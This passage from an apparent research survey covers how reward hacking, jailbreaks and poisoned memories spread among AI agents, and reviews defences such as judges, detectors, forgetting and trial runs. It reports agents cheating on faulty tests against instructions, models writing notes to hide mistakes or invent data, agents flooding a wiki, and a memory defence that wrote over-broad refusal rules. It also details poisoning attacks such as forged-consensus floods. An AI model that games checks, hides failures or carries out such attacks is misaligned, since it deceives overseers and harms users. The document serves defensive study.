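If an agent sees five solutions, copies a lone cheat 10% of the time and passes honestly 80% of the time, R is 0.625 and cheating dies out. If the tasks are so hard that it passes honestly only 20% of the time, R is 2.5 and cheating spreads, because there are fewer honest successes to dilute the cheats. Similarly, poisoned rollouts in GRPO have the most influence on questions that honest models usually get wrong.

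Hu and colleagues estimated R for two Gemini models, on all tasks and on hard ones. In every case but one, R was below 1 and cheating declined in the chains. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks when the cheating code included comments that justified the cheat. There, R was 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) and cheating grew. Without the comments, R for the same model and tasks was below 1.

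The formula also predicted that cheating would stop growing at 53% honest additions when the researchers mixed honest solutions into the candidates for sharing. Cheating grew with no additions, held steady at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. A filter has a similar effect because it multiplies R by the ratio of its acceptance rate for cheats to its acceptance rate for other solutions. To bring R from 3.40 to below 1, it would have to accept cheats less than 29% as often as other solutions. An imperfect filter can therefore stop a lesson from spreading even if some agents still learn it. But an R below 1 guarantees decline only when cheats are rare, so an attacker who fills much of the pool at the start might still succeed.

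### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied the loop among released models that nobody had trained to cheat. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once for every round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, so every correct solution failed. Agents were instructed not to use special tricks to pass the tests and to report a task they couldn't complete.

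Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which told agents that code counted as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Once a teammate's cheat was recorded as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

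Experience records normally carry a similar label, and correcting it only partly reduces copying. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. The rejected code still showed them a way to pass the faulty test. Systems that keep failed attempts for agents to learn from may therefore also spread the tricks in those attempts.

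Vaid built twelve networks of 256 agents to test how far one cheat could spread. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

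Contagion can't explain all of that growth. Each network had 191 agents that were free to choose, and 11% of them is about 21, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours. Some agents evidently found the trick on their own. Seeing others fail may have led them to it. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did with an empty record. The task also mattered a great deal, since none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem. The evidence that exposure causes cheating comes mainly from the smaller experiments, which changed only what an agent saw in the record.

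Fourteen of the experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, and models differ widely. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. But Hu and colleagues found almost the opposite ranking with older models. After seeing ten solutions from a cheating model with 14 billion parameters, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. When GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it could try again, it cheated in up to 29.5% of cases, so an operator can't safely assume that a model is immune because it ignored a bad example once.

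The records of cheating also outlasted the agents' habit of cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, even though the record for the new problem was empty. Agents that had seen none cheated on 32%. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, it cheated on 39% of problems if the earlier agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. Cheating in these experiments was therefore mostly a response to what agents could see at the time. Training on the records might produce a more lasting habit, but Vaid leaves that question open.

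Honest agents could slow the spread by warning the others. When the record contained one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning in the team's chat, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. Timing mattered, because 82% still cheated after a warning if the record showed the cheat as accepted.

### How a lesson changes as agents pass it on

A lesson keeps spreading only if it survives each agent's retelling. *A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024; published at ACL 2025) shows how a planted text can fail to survive. The researchers simulated groups of agents that each had a separate memory. In each conversation between two agents, one asked a question, the other searched its memory and answered, and the first saved the answer. A single attacker tried to convince the whole group of a false claim, such as one about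 which restaurant was best.

The attacker's text included a string of characters that made searches more likely to return it. Agents gradually lost the string as they answered in their own words, so after about three retellings searches no longer favoured the false answer. In groups of 100 agents, this attack misled agents on 32% of questions at its peak. When Men and colleagues added a string that made the model repeat the whole text, the figure rose to 85%. Even with this second string, the attack reached only 44% in groups where agents in a line could talk only to their neighbours. The researchers ran the tests on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and tuned the strings by optimisation, so newer models might respond differently.

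Papadopoulos and colleagues used ordinary persuasion instead. Their messages urged an agent to adopt a belief and pass it on, through chains of up to ten agents. The system wiped each agent's conversation after a meeting, so a message survived only if the agent had saved it in a file. Some messages kept spreading while their content changed. In one chain, a claim about American technology's dominance turned into a remark about the agents' dependence on their operating system. The evolved messages that kept their content often did so by asking agents to copy text word for word. Harmful messages spread less well than benign ones, and a brief warning in an agent's standing instructions stopped nearly all of them.

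In the cheating experiments, by contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro agents added more comments defending the cheat, and more persuasive ones, as they handed code down the chain on hard tasks. Hu and colleagues then had an agent from the end of the chain share a memory of past work with clean agents. Qwen3-235B cheated in 61.3% of its submissions, compared with 19.7% when it shared a memory with the model that had started the chain. An inspector who looked only at the attacker's original record would therefore underestimate the risk from its successors.

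The difference probably arises because a trick that passes a test has to keep working, or the next agent never receives it. A hidden string, by contrast, loses its effect if an agent paraphrases it, and a belief can drift because nothing in the agents' work depends on it. Experience records are more like the trick. The system also shares them routinely, so no agent has to be persuaded to pass them on, and a bad lesson can spread as long as it shows up in the agent's work.

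### Notes that a model leaves for itself

The contributor and the receiver can be the same model at different times. A long task may involve more text than a model can process at once, so some systems have the model summarise its progress and continue from the summary in a fresh context. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in training had written unauthorised instructions into such summaries. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the company's reports.

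In a training run for one unreleased model, OpenAI found 27 summaries in which the model had written instructions that resembled an attack on itself. The model ignored some of these instructions in the next context. In one case, it followed an invented rule that its answer must be very short and cite nothing, and it failed the task. The instructions were rare and hard to reproduce, and OpenAI suspects that a fault in how the model ended its summaries contributed to them.

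A closer parallel to a bad lesson in a shared pool comes from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some summaries carried into the next context encouraged the model to hide a mistake or make up missing data, and it often did. OpenAI's monitoring flagged 2.15% of summaries in that training and 0.27% in the later training of GPT-6 Astra. These figures don't measure how often deployed models behave this way. According to OpenAI, if hiding a failure earns more reward, so does passing on the instruction to hide it. A network that rewards contributors for apparent success could give agents the same incentive to pass bad lessons to each other.

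### How long poison stays in memory

A lesson can outlast its source even if it never reaches another agent. *MemoryDojo* inserts one poisoned observation into the result of a tool call and follows its effects through 155 sequences of tasks. The main tests used GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems. In sequences that stayed within one type of work, such as banking or travel, the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. After the researchers tuned the attack to each system, the range was 30% to 71%.

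The benchmark distinguishes poison that stays where the system first wrote it from poison in entries that the system wrote or rewrote later. Among later sessions that retrieved poison, 18% to 40% got at least some of it from these later entries when the attack was untuned, and 37% to 63% did when it was tuned. This is in effect the feedback loop inside one agent's memory, in which the agent retrieves the poison, acts on it, and saves a new account that contains it.

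In mixed sequences of up to 60 sessions, the attack affected fewer tasks over time in four of the five systems. In Letta, it still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. Letta keeps part of its memory permanently in the agent's prompt, so the agent sees any poison stored there without a search having to retrieve it.

That advantage disappeared when the memory already held about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation. Letta then rarely retrieved the poison and never acted on it in a later session, and the other systems acted on it in only 1.5% to 5.3% of later tasks. These small percentages add up over many tasks, and with Memora the attack still took effect at least once in 45% of runs. A large memory of ordinary conversation makes each use of the poison less likely, but that may not be enough protection if one use can cause serious damage.

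A rule may fade more slowly than a stored episode, because an agent can apply it to every task of a certain kind. Noor and Jiang tracked an over-broad rule that the SED defence had written after a staged attack. One poisoned episode had the same effect as several. During later harmless use, the agent's success on legitimate requests recovered from 36% to roughly 60–65%, but the rule stayed in memory, and requests to add several people at once were still affected. The recovery may be smaller than it looks, since a second batch of poisoned runs scored 52% without any period of harmless use.

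SED writes rules only from runs that its judge labels harmful. An unnecessary refusal causes no obvious harm, so SED may get little evidence that its rule is too broad. The judge also sometimes labelled legitimate actions harmful, which could produce restrictive rules even without an attacker. The staged attack works only on agents that follow the hidden instruction. Nemotron and gpt-oss-120b followed it in most tests, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 never did.

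### Why deleting a record doesn't delete its lesson

Suppose an operator discovers the original poisoned record after three rounds with R = 2. By then 15 agents have the lesson, including the first. Deleting the record doesn't remove the lesson from the eight agents that learned it most recently, and they pass it to about 16 more.

Even within one system, a deleted entry can return. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) describes a test in which researchers deleted a travel itinerary from an agent's memory and confirmed it was gone from the database. After the agent had been idle for 11 minutes, an entry reappeared. The original conversation was still available, so the system could extract the information again. The operator would have needed to delete the conversation as well as the entry.

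In the Zhuque Lab study, most of the attacks through skills survived the deletion of the source records. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) concludes that a repair has to trace everything derived from a record, directly or indirectly. If a model has trained on the record, there is no separate entry to delete. An operator could go back to a copy of the model saved before the training, but would lose whatever it had learned since.

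*When Evidence Changes* (2026) describes a method called MemoRepair that follows such chains. When someone deletes or corrects a source, the method withdraws everything that the source influenced. It then decides which repaired versions to publish again by weighing their value against the resources required. Another method keeps conclusions that have independent support and repeats only the steps that affect the answer. Both methods depend on knowing what influenced what, and agents in a network can easily fail to pass that information to each other. A SAPO package, for example, doesn't list the rollouts that shaped the model that produced it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) cites earlier work that describes verified forgetting as an open problem.

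### Repair by gradual forgetting

An operator who doesn't know which records are poisoned can't follow their chains. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, propose a repair method for this situation, called DREAM, which reduces the influence of suspicious records instead of deleting them. The system stores each record with a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a weight w between 0 and 1. When the agent searches its memory, it multiplies each record's similarity to the query by w, so a record with a low weight seldom comes up. The repair runs between tasks:

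1. The method adds a little random noise to every record's vector.
2. It scores how stable each record is, using the similarity between the noisy and the original vector and a comparison with the average of all records.
3. It treats records that score unusually low as suspicious. Suspicion s builds up if a record keeps scoring low, and fades if it doesn't.
4. It lowers the weights of suspicious records and raises those of stable records that have proved useful.

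In each round, a suspicious record's weight shrinks by the factor exp(−λ), where

λ = λ₀(1 + a·s)(1 − c)

Here λ₀ is the basic rate of forgetting, a sets how much suspicion speeds it up, and c measures how useful the record has been so far. With λ₀ = 0.1 and a = 4, a fully suspicious record that has never been useful keeps 8% of its weight after five rounds. An equally suspicious record with c = 0.8 keeps 61%.

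Gradual forgetting reduces the harm of wrongly suspecting an honest record, because the record can recover. In the researchers' tests, DREAM reduced the success of backdoor attacks by more than 95% and used up to 37.7% fewer tokens than A-MemGuard, an existing defence. In a multi-agent test with malicious information, the agents completed 92.96% of their tasks.

DREAM seems less suited to poisoned experience that looks like ordinary success. A planted habit that solves most tasks would earn a high c, which protects it. The stability test adds noise that is equally strong in every direction, so the similarity between a noisy vector and the original depends on chance and on the vector's length, not on what the record means. Detection therefore depends mostly on comparing each record with the average record, and a true log that someone chose because it misleads may not stand out in that comparison.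 DREAM also assumes that only a small fraction of the records are malicious, which may no longer hold once honest agents have begun to repeat a lesson. Lowering a record's weight wouldn't affect skills or other agents' records that already derive from it.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, no public report seems to document a case in a working network where someone planted a record and honest agents passed the lesson on. Several incidents contain parts of this sequence. *MemoryDojo* cites threat reports from security teams, including one by Microsoft in February 2026 on manipulating AI memory for profit. Attackers are therefore already interested in what agents remember, but they can manipulate one assistant's memory without the lesson spreading to other agents.

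Agents can fill a public wiki with text without anyone's permission. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that in September 2026, researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Other agents could have read the posts, but the finding does not show that any learned something harmful from them.

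The closest case is an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, disclosed in July 2026, which involved no outside attacker. In its account of the attack, OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from one another as one of four patterns that contributed. This shows that influence between agents can contribute to a serious incident, but it doesn't establish that poisoned or contaminated experience records carried that influence.

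The lack of a documented attack is only weak reassurance. Few open networks of this kind have run at scale, so attackers have had few targets. A successful attack would also be hard to recognise, because by the time anyone noticed the damage, most of the records containing the bad lesson could carry the names of honest contributors. Companies also don't always report what they find. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the wiki incident before the researchers did.

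## Detecting bad records by their content

A bad lesson is hard to remove once honest agents have begun to repeat it, so it is better for a receiver never to learn it. A receiver that knows nothing about a record's sender can still examine the record. It can calculate whether its own model could have written the text, have a second model judge the text, compare the record with others, or test the lesson before keeping it.

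### Could the receiver's own model have written it?

A language model writes text by giving every possible next token a probability and picking one of the likelier ones. In Blagoev and colleagues' experiments on poisoned rollouts, the models picked only from the 50 most likely tokens at each position. If all nodes run the same model with this setting, every token in an honest attempt must be among the receiver's own top 50 at that position. The receiver can check this by running the text through its model once, which takes much less time than writing it.

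This check stopped the inserted phrase and the imported code library, but not the false arithmetic. Blagoev and colleagues suspect that 5, though far less likely than 4, is still among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =". Training on the attempts that pass then makes 5 even more likely. The check also let through the needlessly long solutions, because the shared model had written them. The attacker had the model answer each question 80 times and submitted the longest correct answer.

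In a stricter version, each contributor would also publish its random seed, the number that determines the model's random picks. If every machine did its arithmetic identically to the last bit, another node could regenerate the attempt and reject it if anything differed. Blagoev and colleagues think this could be a perfect defence, but they did not build it. It probably wouldn't stop the long solutions unless someone other than the contributor chose the seed, since an attacker could try 80 seeds and submit the longest answer.

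Both versions need nodes with identical weights. In a swarm of different models, each node would have to keep a copy of every other participant's model, which isn't feasible. The check also favours records from which the receiver would learn little. A solution from a stronger model or a person may be useful precisely because it contains steps that the receiver's model would never have taken. Records from a copy of the shared model with a hidden trait would probably pass, since subliminal learning doesn't depend on unusual wording.

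### Having another model judge the text

A judge model can read text from any source, so this defence also works in mixed swarms. Blagoev and colleagues had each node pass every attempt to a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. They instructed it to check each sentence and calculation, write a short criticism, and then accept or reject the attempt. A rejected attempt received zero reward, even if its final answer was right.

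The judge completely stopped the inserted phrase and the code library. The false sum still spread for about 50 rounds before the honest models unlearned it. Long solutions got through again, because a judge can't reliably tell a thorough honest solution from one that somebody picked for its length. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a separate length limit for each kind of task.

The advantage formula may help explain why the false sum took so long to disappear, though nobody has measured this effect. Suppose six of the twelve attempts in a group are correct and poisoned, and the rest fail. Without a judge, each of the six has an advantage of +1. If the judge rejects five of them and misses one, that one is the only success in the group, and its advantage rises to about +3.3. The five rejected attempts now count against the false sum, with an advantage of about −0.3 each. The attack is therefore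 weaker overall, but much less so than one would expect with five of the six poisoned attempts rejected.

To see how much the judge mattered, the researchers collected 100 poisoned attempts from each of two attacks and had each judge read every attempt four times. They used the reference solutions that come with the GSM8K problems as the honest solutions.

| Judge | Accepted: false arithmetic | Accepted: inserted phrase | Accepted: honest solutions |
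|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, reasons first | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 14 billion, reasons first | 1.54% | 3.75% | 74.75% |
| 14 billion, verdict only | 19.44% | 86% | 95% |
| 32 billion, reasons first | 1.23% | 37% | 96% |

The 14-billion-parameter judge detected far more of the inserted phrases when it reasoned before giving its verdict. Without that reasoning, it missed most of them, even though they had nothing to do with the problem.

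The largest judge was the best at arithmetic and accepted nearly all honest solutions, but it let through 37% of the inserted phrases. Its written reasoning often didn't mention the phrase. Blagoev and colleagues expect larger models to concentrate on the task and ignore irrelevant additions, but the smallest judge did equally badly, so size can't be the whole explanation. The 14-billion-parameter judge also rejected the most honest solutions, so some of its success may come from general strictness. These models date from 2024, and current ones would probably catch more. Still, an operator can't assume that a judge that is better at the task is better at spotting poison.

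A node could save computation by using the model in training as the judge, but this failed completely against the false sum. At first, the model was too weak to give clear verdicts. Later, it accepted everything. Training rewarded it for correct answers and never for rejecting a poisoned attempt, so accepting every high-scoring attempt was the best way to earn reward.

None of the attackers in these tests tried to get around a defence, and Blagoev and colleagues warn that an attacker could add text that manipulates the judge. The results on OEP and on finished skills suggest that judges also do much worse against records that look like ordinary good work. Pan and colleagues report that, in MemForm, a judge lowered the average attack success rate on DeepSeek-V4-Flash by only 1.3 percentage points.

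### How many honest records a judge rejects

If poisoned records are rare, a judge with these acceptance rates rejects many more honest records than poisoned ones. In a pool of 10,000 records where 1%, or 100, contain an inserted phrase, the 14-billion-parameter judge would reject about 96 of the poisoned records. It would also reject 25.25% of the 9,900 honest records, or about 2,500, which is about 26 honest records for every poisoned one.

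| Judge | Poisoned records rejected, of 100 | Honest records rejected, of 9,900 | Honest rejected per poisoned | Poisoned share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, reasons first | 62 | 1,663 | 27 | 0.46% |
| 14 billion, reasons first | 96 | 2,500 | 26 | 0.05% |
| 14 billion, verdict only | 14 | 495 | 35 | 0.91% |
| 32 billion, reasons first | 63 | 396 | 6 | 0.39% |

The 14-billion-parameter judge still works well as a filter, because it reduces the poisoned share to a twentieth of what it was. An operator who skips the records it rejects needs about a third more honest ones to end up with the same number, which may be acceptable if records are plentiful.

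A rejection is very poor evidence against the contributor, however, since fewer than 4% of the rejected records are poisoned. If the judge's mistakes are independent, an honest contributor who submits ten records has about a 95% chance of having at least one rejected. An operator therefore can't ban contributors after a single rejection, and people who review the rejected records by hand will spend most of their time on honest records.

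In these experiments, a correct honest solution that the judge rejects gets a reward of zero, so training treats it as a failure and pushes the model away from it instead of just skipping it. A quarter of all attempts came from the attacker, and at that rate the same judge rejects only about 0.8 honest attempts for each poisoned one. This ratio gets worse as poison becomes rarer, and a well-run pool would presumably contain little poison.

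### Why detectors for prompt injection miss stored poison

An operator might instead use a detector built to find prompt injection, since poison often reaches an agent's memory through the same web pages, emails and files that carry prompt injections. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* tested this with MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attacks and 2,997 harmless inputs. The benchmark divides attacks into strong-signal ones, which contain something recognisable, such as a command to remember a false preference, and weak-signal ones, which look like legitimate information. One kind of weak-signal attack is a made-up record of a successful task, written in the format the agent uses for its own experience.

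| Detector | All attacks detected | Strong-signal attacks detected | Weak-signal attacks detected | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |

DataFilter flagged harmless inputs more than twice as often as attacks. PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model, did best. In a pool where 1% of records are poisoned, it would flag about 1.5 honest records for each poisoned one, far fewer than the judges above. But it missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks, which most resemble poisoned experience records.

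The researchers then retrained or adapted three of the detectors for memory poisoning. PIGuard caught more weak-signal attacks (46.66%) but slightly fewer strong-signal ones, and it flagged harmless inputs sixteen times as often as before. PromptArmor's overall detection rate fell to 61.6%. The researchers conclude that the weakness is structural, because a detector that looks for commands will find none in a plausible record. A false network policy reads like a real one, and a system can recognise it only by knowing what the agent may store and act on. The researchers therefore recommend checking records when the agent writes them to memory.

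With gpt-oss-120b as the model, the agent OpenClaw stored 31.67% of the invented records of success, and the agent HERMES stored 73.33%. OpenClaw later acted on 11.72% of those it had stored, and HERMES on 35.45%. Much of the difference comes from how freely each agent writes to memory and whether it loads that memory automatically. A stricter rule about what to store could therefore prevent many attacks even if the agent recognised none of them.

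### Comparing records with one another

Checking records one at a time could miss some attacks, even if every check were perfect. *MemIncept*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes an attacker who sends an agent a set of harmless-looking requests. These leave records in memory that resemble requests victims will make later, so a search tends to return several of the records at once. Together, the records lead the agent to the attacker's goal. The attack worked much better than attacks with one record and about as well as openly malicious records, but it was hard for filters and human readers to detect. A defence against it has to consider the combined effect of records.

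Researchers in distributed computing have long studied how to combine contributions when some participants can't be trusted. They call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, whether because it is malicious or because it is faulty. In federated learning, many computers train a common model on their own data and send proposed changes to its weights to a server, which normally averages them. Suppose five computers propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100 to one weight. The average is 20.8, far larger than the change four of the five proposed, because of a single participant.

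Byzantine-robust aggregation replaces the average with a calculation that extreme values can't move very far. *Giskard* (2026) and *PoCQ* (2026) describe the usual methods:

- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight, which is 1.0 in the example.
- The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, giving about 1.03.
- Krum keeps the one proposal that lies closest to its nearest neighbours.
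- FLTrust gives each proposal a weight according to how similar it is to one that the server calculates from a small, clean dataset.

These methods need information that an open swarm may not have. *PoCQ* points out that one party has to see all the proposals in a round, and that Krum and the trimmed mean also need to know the number of attackers. In a network without a server, each agent combines only what its neighbours send. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) therefore bases its guarantees for robust methods on the local contamination rate, the largest share of poisoned neighbours that any honest agent has. If five of a hundred agents are malicious, the overall rate is 5%, but two of the five might be among an honest agent's four neighbours, and the local rate would then be at least 50%.

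Robust aggregation is hard to apply to rollouts because texts have no median. A system would first have to turn each text into numbers, and the reward is the obvious choice. Blagoev and colleagues considered filtering out attempts with unusual rewards and rejected the idea. Early in training, a model mostly fails, and it improves by learning from the few attempts that succeed, which the filter would remove as outliers.

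The conflict is especially clear in GRPO, whose advantage formula is also a standard measure of outliers. If only one of twelve attempts is correct, its reward is 3.3 standard deviations above the average, so a filter that drops everything beyond three would delete the only success. The filter would also do little against poison, since a correct poisoned attempt earns the same reward as a correct honest one.

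Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, compare the reasoning that records lead to instead of their text or reward. They give the example of a stored rule that an agent should always deal with urgent-looking emails first. The rule seems sensible until a phishing email arrives. They also cite an earlier benchmark in which detectors based on language models missed 66% of poisoned memory entries when they looked at each entry separately. Their method works as follows:

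1. The agent retrieves several records related to its current task.
2. For each record, the model explains how that record bears on the task, and the system reduces the explanation to a short chain of steps.
3. The system scores how far each chain departs from the others and drops records whose chains depart too far.
4. It stores the rejected chains as warnings. Before the agent acts, the system compares its plan with these warnings and has the agent revise the plan if it resembles one.

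Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard reduced attack success rates by more than 95%, and by over 60% for attacks in which the agent's own mistakes go back into memory. A-MemGuard was also the defence that countered reordered records in MemForm. However, when the attacker in MemForm biased which records the agent kept, the attack success rate rose slightly with A-MemGuard, from 68.9% to 69.9%. The method assumes that most records are genuine and that genuine records agree. A biased selection violates the second assumption even if every record in it is genuine.

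An attacker can also violate the first assumption. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack called FARMA that floods the store with forged entries that agree with one another. Once these entries form the majority, A-MemGuard fails because honest records look like the deviations. The attacker may not need a majority of the whole pool, since A-MemGuard compares only the records the agent retrieves. In MemoryGraft, planted records were far more common among retrieved records than in the store as a whole. A set of records designed to be retrieved together, like MemIncept's, could cause the same problem, depending on how many honest records the search returns with them.

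Deshmukh and Das argue in *MemShield* that coordinated attacks show up in metadata, the information attached to entries, while existing defences check only the content. Their first line of defence therefore examines the metadata of a whole batch of entries.

### Trying out the lesson before keeping it

A receiver can also let an agent use the lesson in a safe environment and see what happens. This test doesn't require the text to look suspicious or most other records to be honest. *ExpGuard* uses paired trials. In its example, an agent has learned that routine cleanup means emptying the entire workspace, and now has to delete only temporary files. The researchers save the state of the task just before the agent would read the lesson, then run the task twice from that state. One run uses the original lesson, and the other uses a version in which a language model has replaced the instructions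 with neutral text.

Each run has two results: A, whether an attacker's goal came about, and U, whether the agent completed the legitimate task. Both are 1 for yes and 0 for no. The lesson counts as an attack risk on that task if

A(original) > A(neutral)

and as a risk of task failure if

U(neutral) > U(original)

The agent deletes files it should have kept when given the original cleanup lesson, but not when given the neutral version. The method excludes unclear results instead of counting the lesson as safe. Agents can behave differently from one run to the next, so a careful tester would repeat each pair of runs.

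Running every lesson twice on every task would be slow. *ExpGuard* therefore runs the trials in advance and uses the results to train a second model, which predicts the risk when an agent retrieves a lesson. If the risk is high, a language model rewrites the lesson, and the system assesses it again before the agent sees it. Protection then depends on how well the second model predicts the risk from attacks that the trials didn't include.

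For trained weights, the equivalent is a held-out test, which uses questions that were not in the training data. Such a test revealed the damage from the false sum, but Blagoev and colleagues knew which sum to test.

An ordinary test could easily miss the damage. Suppose the false sum comes up in 1% of questions and reduces accuracy on those from 80% to 10%. Overall accuracy then falls by 0.7 percentage points, which is less than the typical chance error of about 1.8 points on a 500-question test. The drop would be even harder to detect if the model had improved at everything else.

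A rarer target might not come up at all. If a lesson takes effect in one task out of 1,000, a random test of 1,000 tasks has a 37% chance of including no such task. The tester needs about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of including at least one. An attacker who makes the condition ten times rarer raises this to about 30,000, so the tester's work grows much faster than the attacker's. Random testing is very unlikely to include a secret trigger word.

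Trials work better on written rules, because a tester can read when a rule applies and look for situations where it shouldn't. The tester has to try kinds of cases that aren't in the records, since MemForm's over-broad policies worked almost perfectly on the kinds that were.

A test also detects only the faults it measures. Needlessly long solutions and programs that import an attacker's library can both produce perfectly accurate answers. To catch them, the tester has to decide in advance to measure length, resource use and side effects as well as correctness.

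### On arrival, at promotion and at use

The same check can give different results depending on when a system runs it. On arrival, the system has the whole original record but doesn't know what tasks agents will use it for. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, propose a defence called AM-Sentry that checks entries on arrival and again when an agent retrieves them. In the middle of its three levels of strictness, a judge gives each entry four scores between 0 and 1: origin o, trust r, type t and usefulness u. The system stores the entry only if

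0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4 and t(1 − o) < 0.6

A direct instruction has t = 1, a workflow 0.7 and a fact 0. An email from an untrusted sender has o = 0.2, so an instruction in it scores 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8 and the system rejects it. A workflow from the same sender scores 0.56, and the system stores it if it seems useful enough. A fact scores 0, so it passes the second test whoever sent it. A poisoned experience record would probably count as a workflow. The strictest level adds a seven-point checklist and a second judge, which looks for signs that the entry manipulated the first judge. Without a defence, the system stored the poison in about 98% of the researchers' own attack attempts. They report that AM-Sentry greatly reduces the attack's success with little loss of usefulness.

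A system should run tests that take a lot of time or compute when it promotes a rule, because it promotes the rule once but many agents may then use it thousands of times. At that point, the system also has all the supporting records and can compare them with the finished rule. It should examine both, since a judge that flagged nearly all of SkillJack's raw records flagged only a small share of the skills that SkillX made from them.

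The system can check a record against a specific task only when an agent is about to use it, because the task isn't known earlier. This check may show that a lesson that seemed sensible in general is wrong for the task. But it has to be quick because the agent is waiting, and the system has to repeat it each time a record is used. The system may also have only a summary of the original record at that point.

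In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) compared screening records on arrival with screening them at the time of use. They ran 360 attacks from MPBench on their own memory system, MilaMem, and used a language model to screen the records.

| When the model screens memories | Attacks that did not influence the answer | Same, for the most successful type of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 40.00% | 25.00% |
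| On arrival | 85.00% | 68.33% |
| At use | 82.22% | 65.00% |
| Both | 88.61% | 68.33% |

The second screen added surprisingly little. Without screening, 60% of attacks succeeded. Screening on arrival let through a quarter of those, and screening at use let through about 30% of them. If the screens' mistakes were unrelated, only about 4% of all attacks would have got past both, but 11.39% did. The screens evidently tend to miss the same attacks, which makes sense if both use a language model to look for suspicious content. A different kind of check at the second stage, such as a trial, might add more than another judge. The tests involved one user's private memory in conversations, so the figures could differ for a shared pool.

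Screening records on arrival can also discard useful ones. In a separate test, Goel and colleagues had the system enforce users' rules about what it could store, and its recall of permitted facts fell from 100% to 84.47%. A system can't reconsider a record it has discarded, but if it stores the record and withholds it from one task, it can still show it for another.

*MemSecBench* (2026) followed poisoned memories from storage to action in 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. On average, poisoning the memory succeeded in 84.2% of cases and the complete attack in 50.3%. The largest drop in success came when the agent decided whether to adopt what it had retrieved. Checking only the memory's contents would therefore overestimate the harm, and testing only one agent's behaviour could miss poison that another model would act on.

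A system can also save the result of one check for use in the next. *MemGuard* (2026), a different system from A-MemGuard, attaches the outcome of each verification to the record, along with how confident the verifier was, how often agents have used the record, and which other records contradict it. It uses this information when retrieving, merging and removing records. MemGuard did better than ReasoningBank in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 5.3 to 7.9 percentage points on WebArena. Filtering records only once also helped, but less. The benchmarks measured how well agents complete tasks, so the results are more relevant to contaminated records than to a determined attacker.

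If all these checks miss a bad record, the harm it causes can still help identify it. *MemAudit* (2026) starts from a bad outcome and ranks the stored records by how likely they are to have caused it. On question answering, deleting the suspected records reduced the attack's success rate from 70% to 0% with GPT-4o and from 70% to 10% with DeepSeek. Deleting random records, or the ones the agent retrieved most often, worked less well. The method can be used only after someone has noticed a bad outcome.

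Nodes have fewer chances to screen records when they train a model on rollouts, because the model never retrieves the records again. A node can check the text before the update. After that, it can only test the model and, if it finds a problem, go back to an earlier copy.

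## Proving where a record came from

A judge that reads only the text will often pass a poisoned record that looks like ordinary good work. A receiver can also ask for evidence of who submitted the record, which model produced it, or what computation led to it. This evidence can show that a record is authentic, but not that it is true or that its lesson holds elsewhere. Few systems offer it so far. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found that few reported protecting records against tampering.

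### Digital signatures

A contributor who signs records has two keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that anyone can use to check its signatures. Signing works like this:

1. The contributor's software writes the record in a fixed format, so that the same content always produces the same data.
2. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data that changes if anyone alters even one character.
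3. It uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature and attaches this to the record.
4. The receiver computes the hash again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches.

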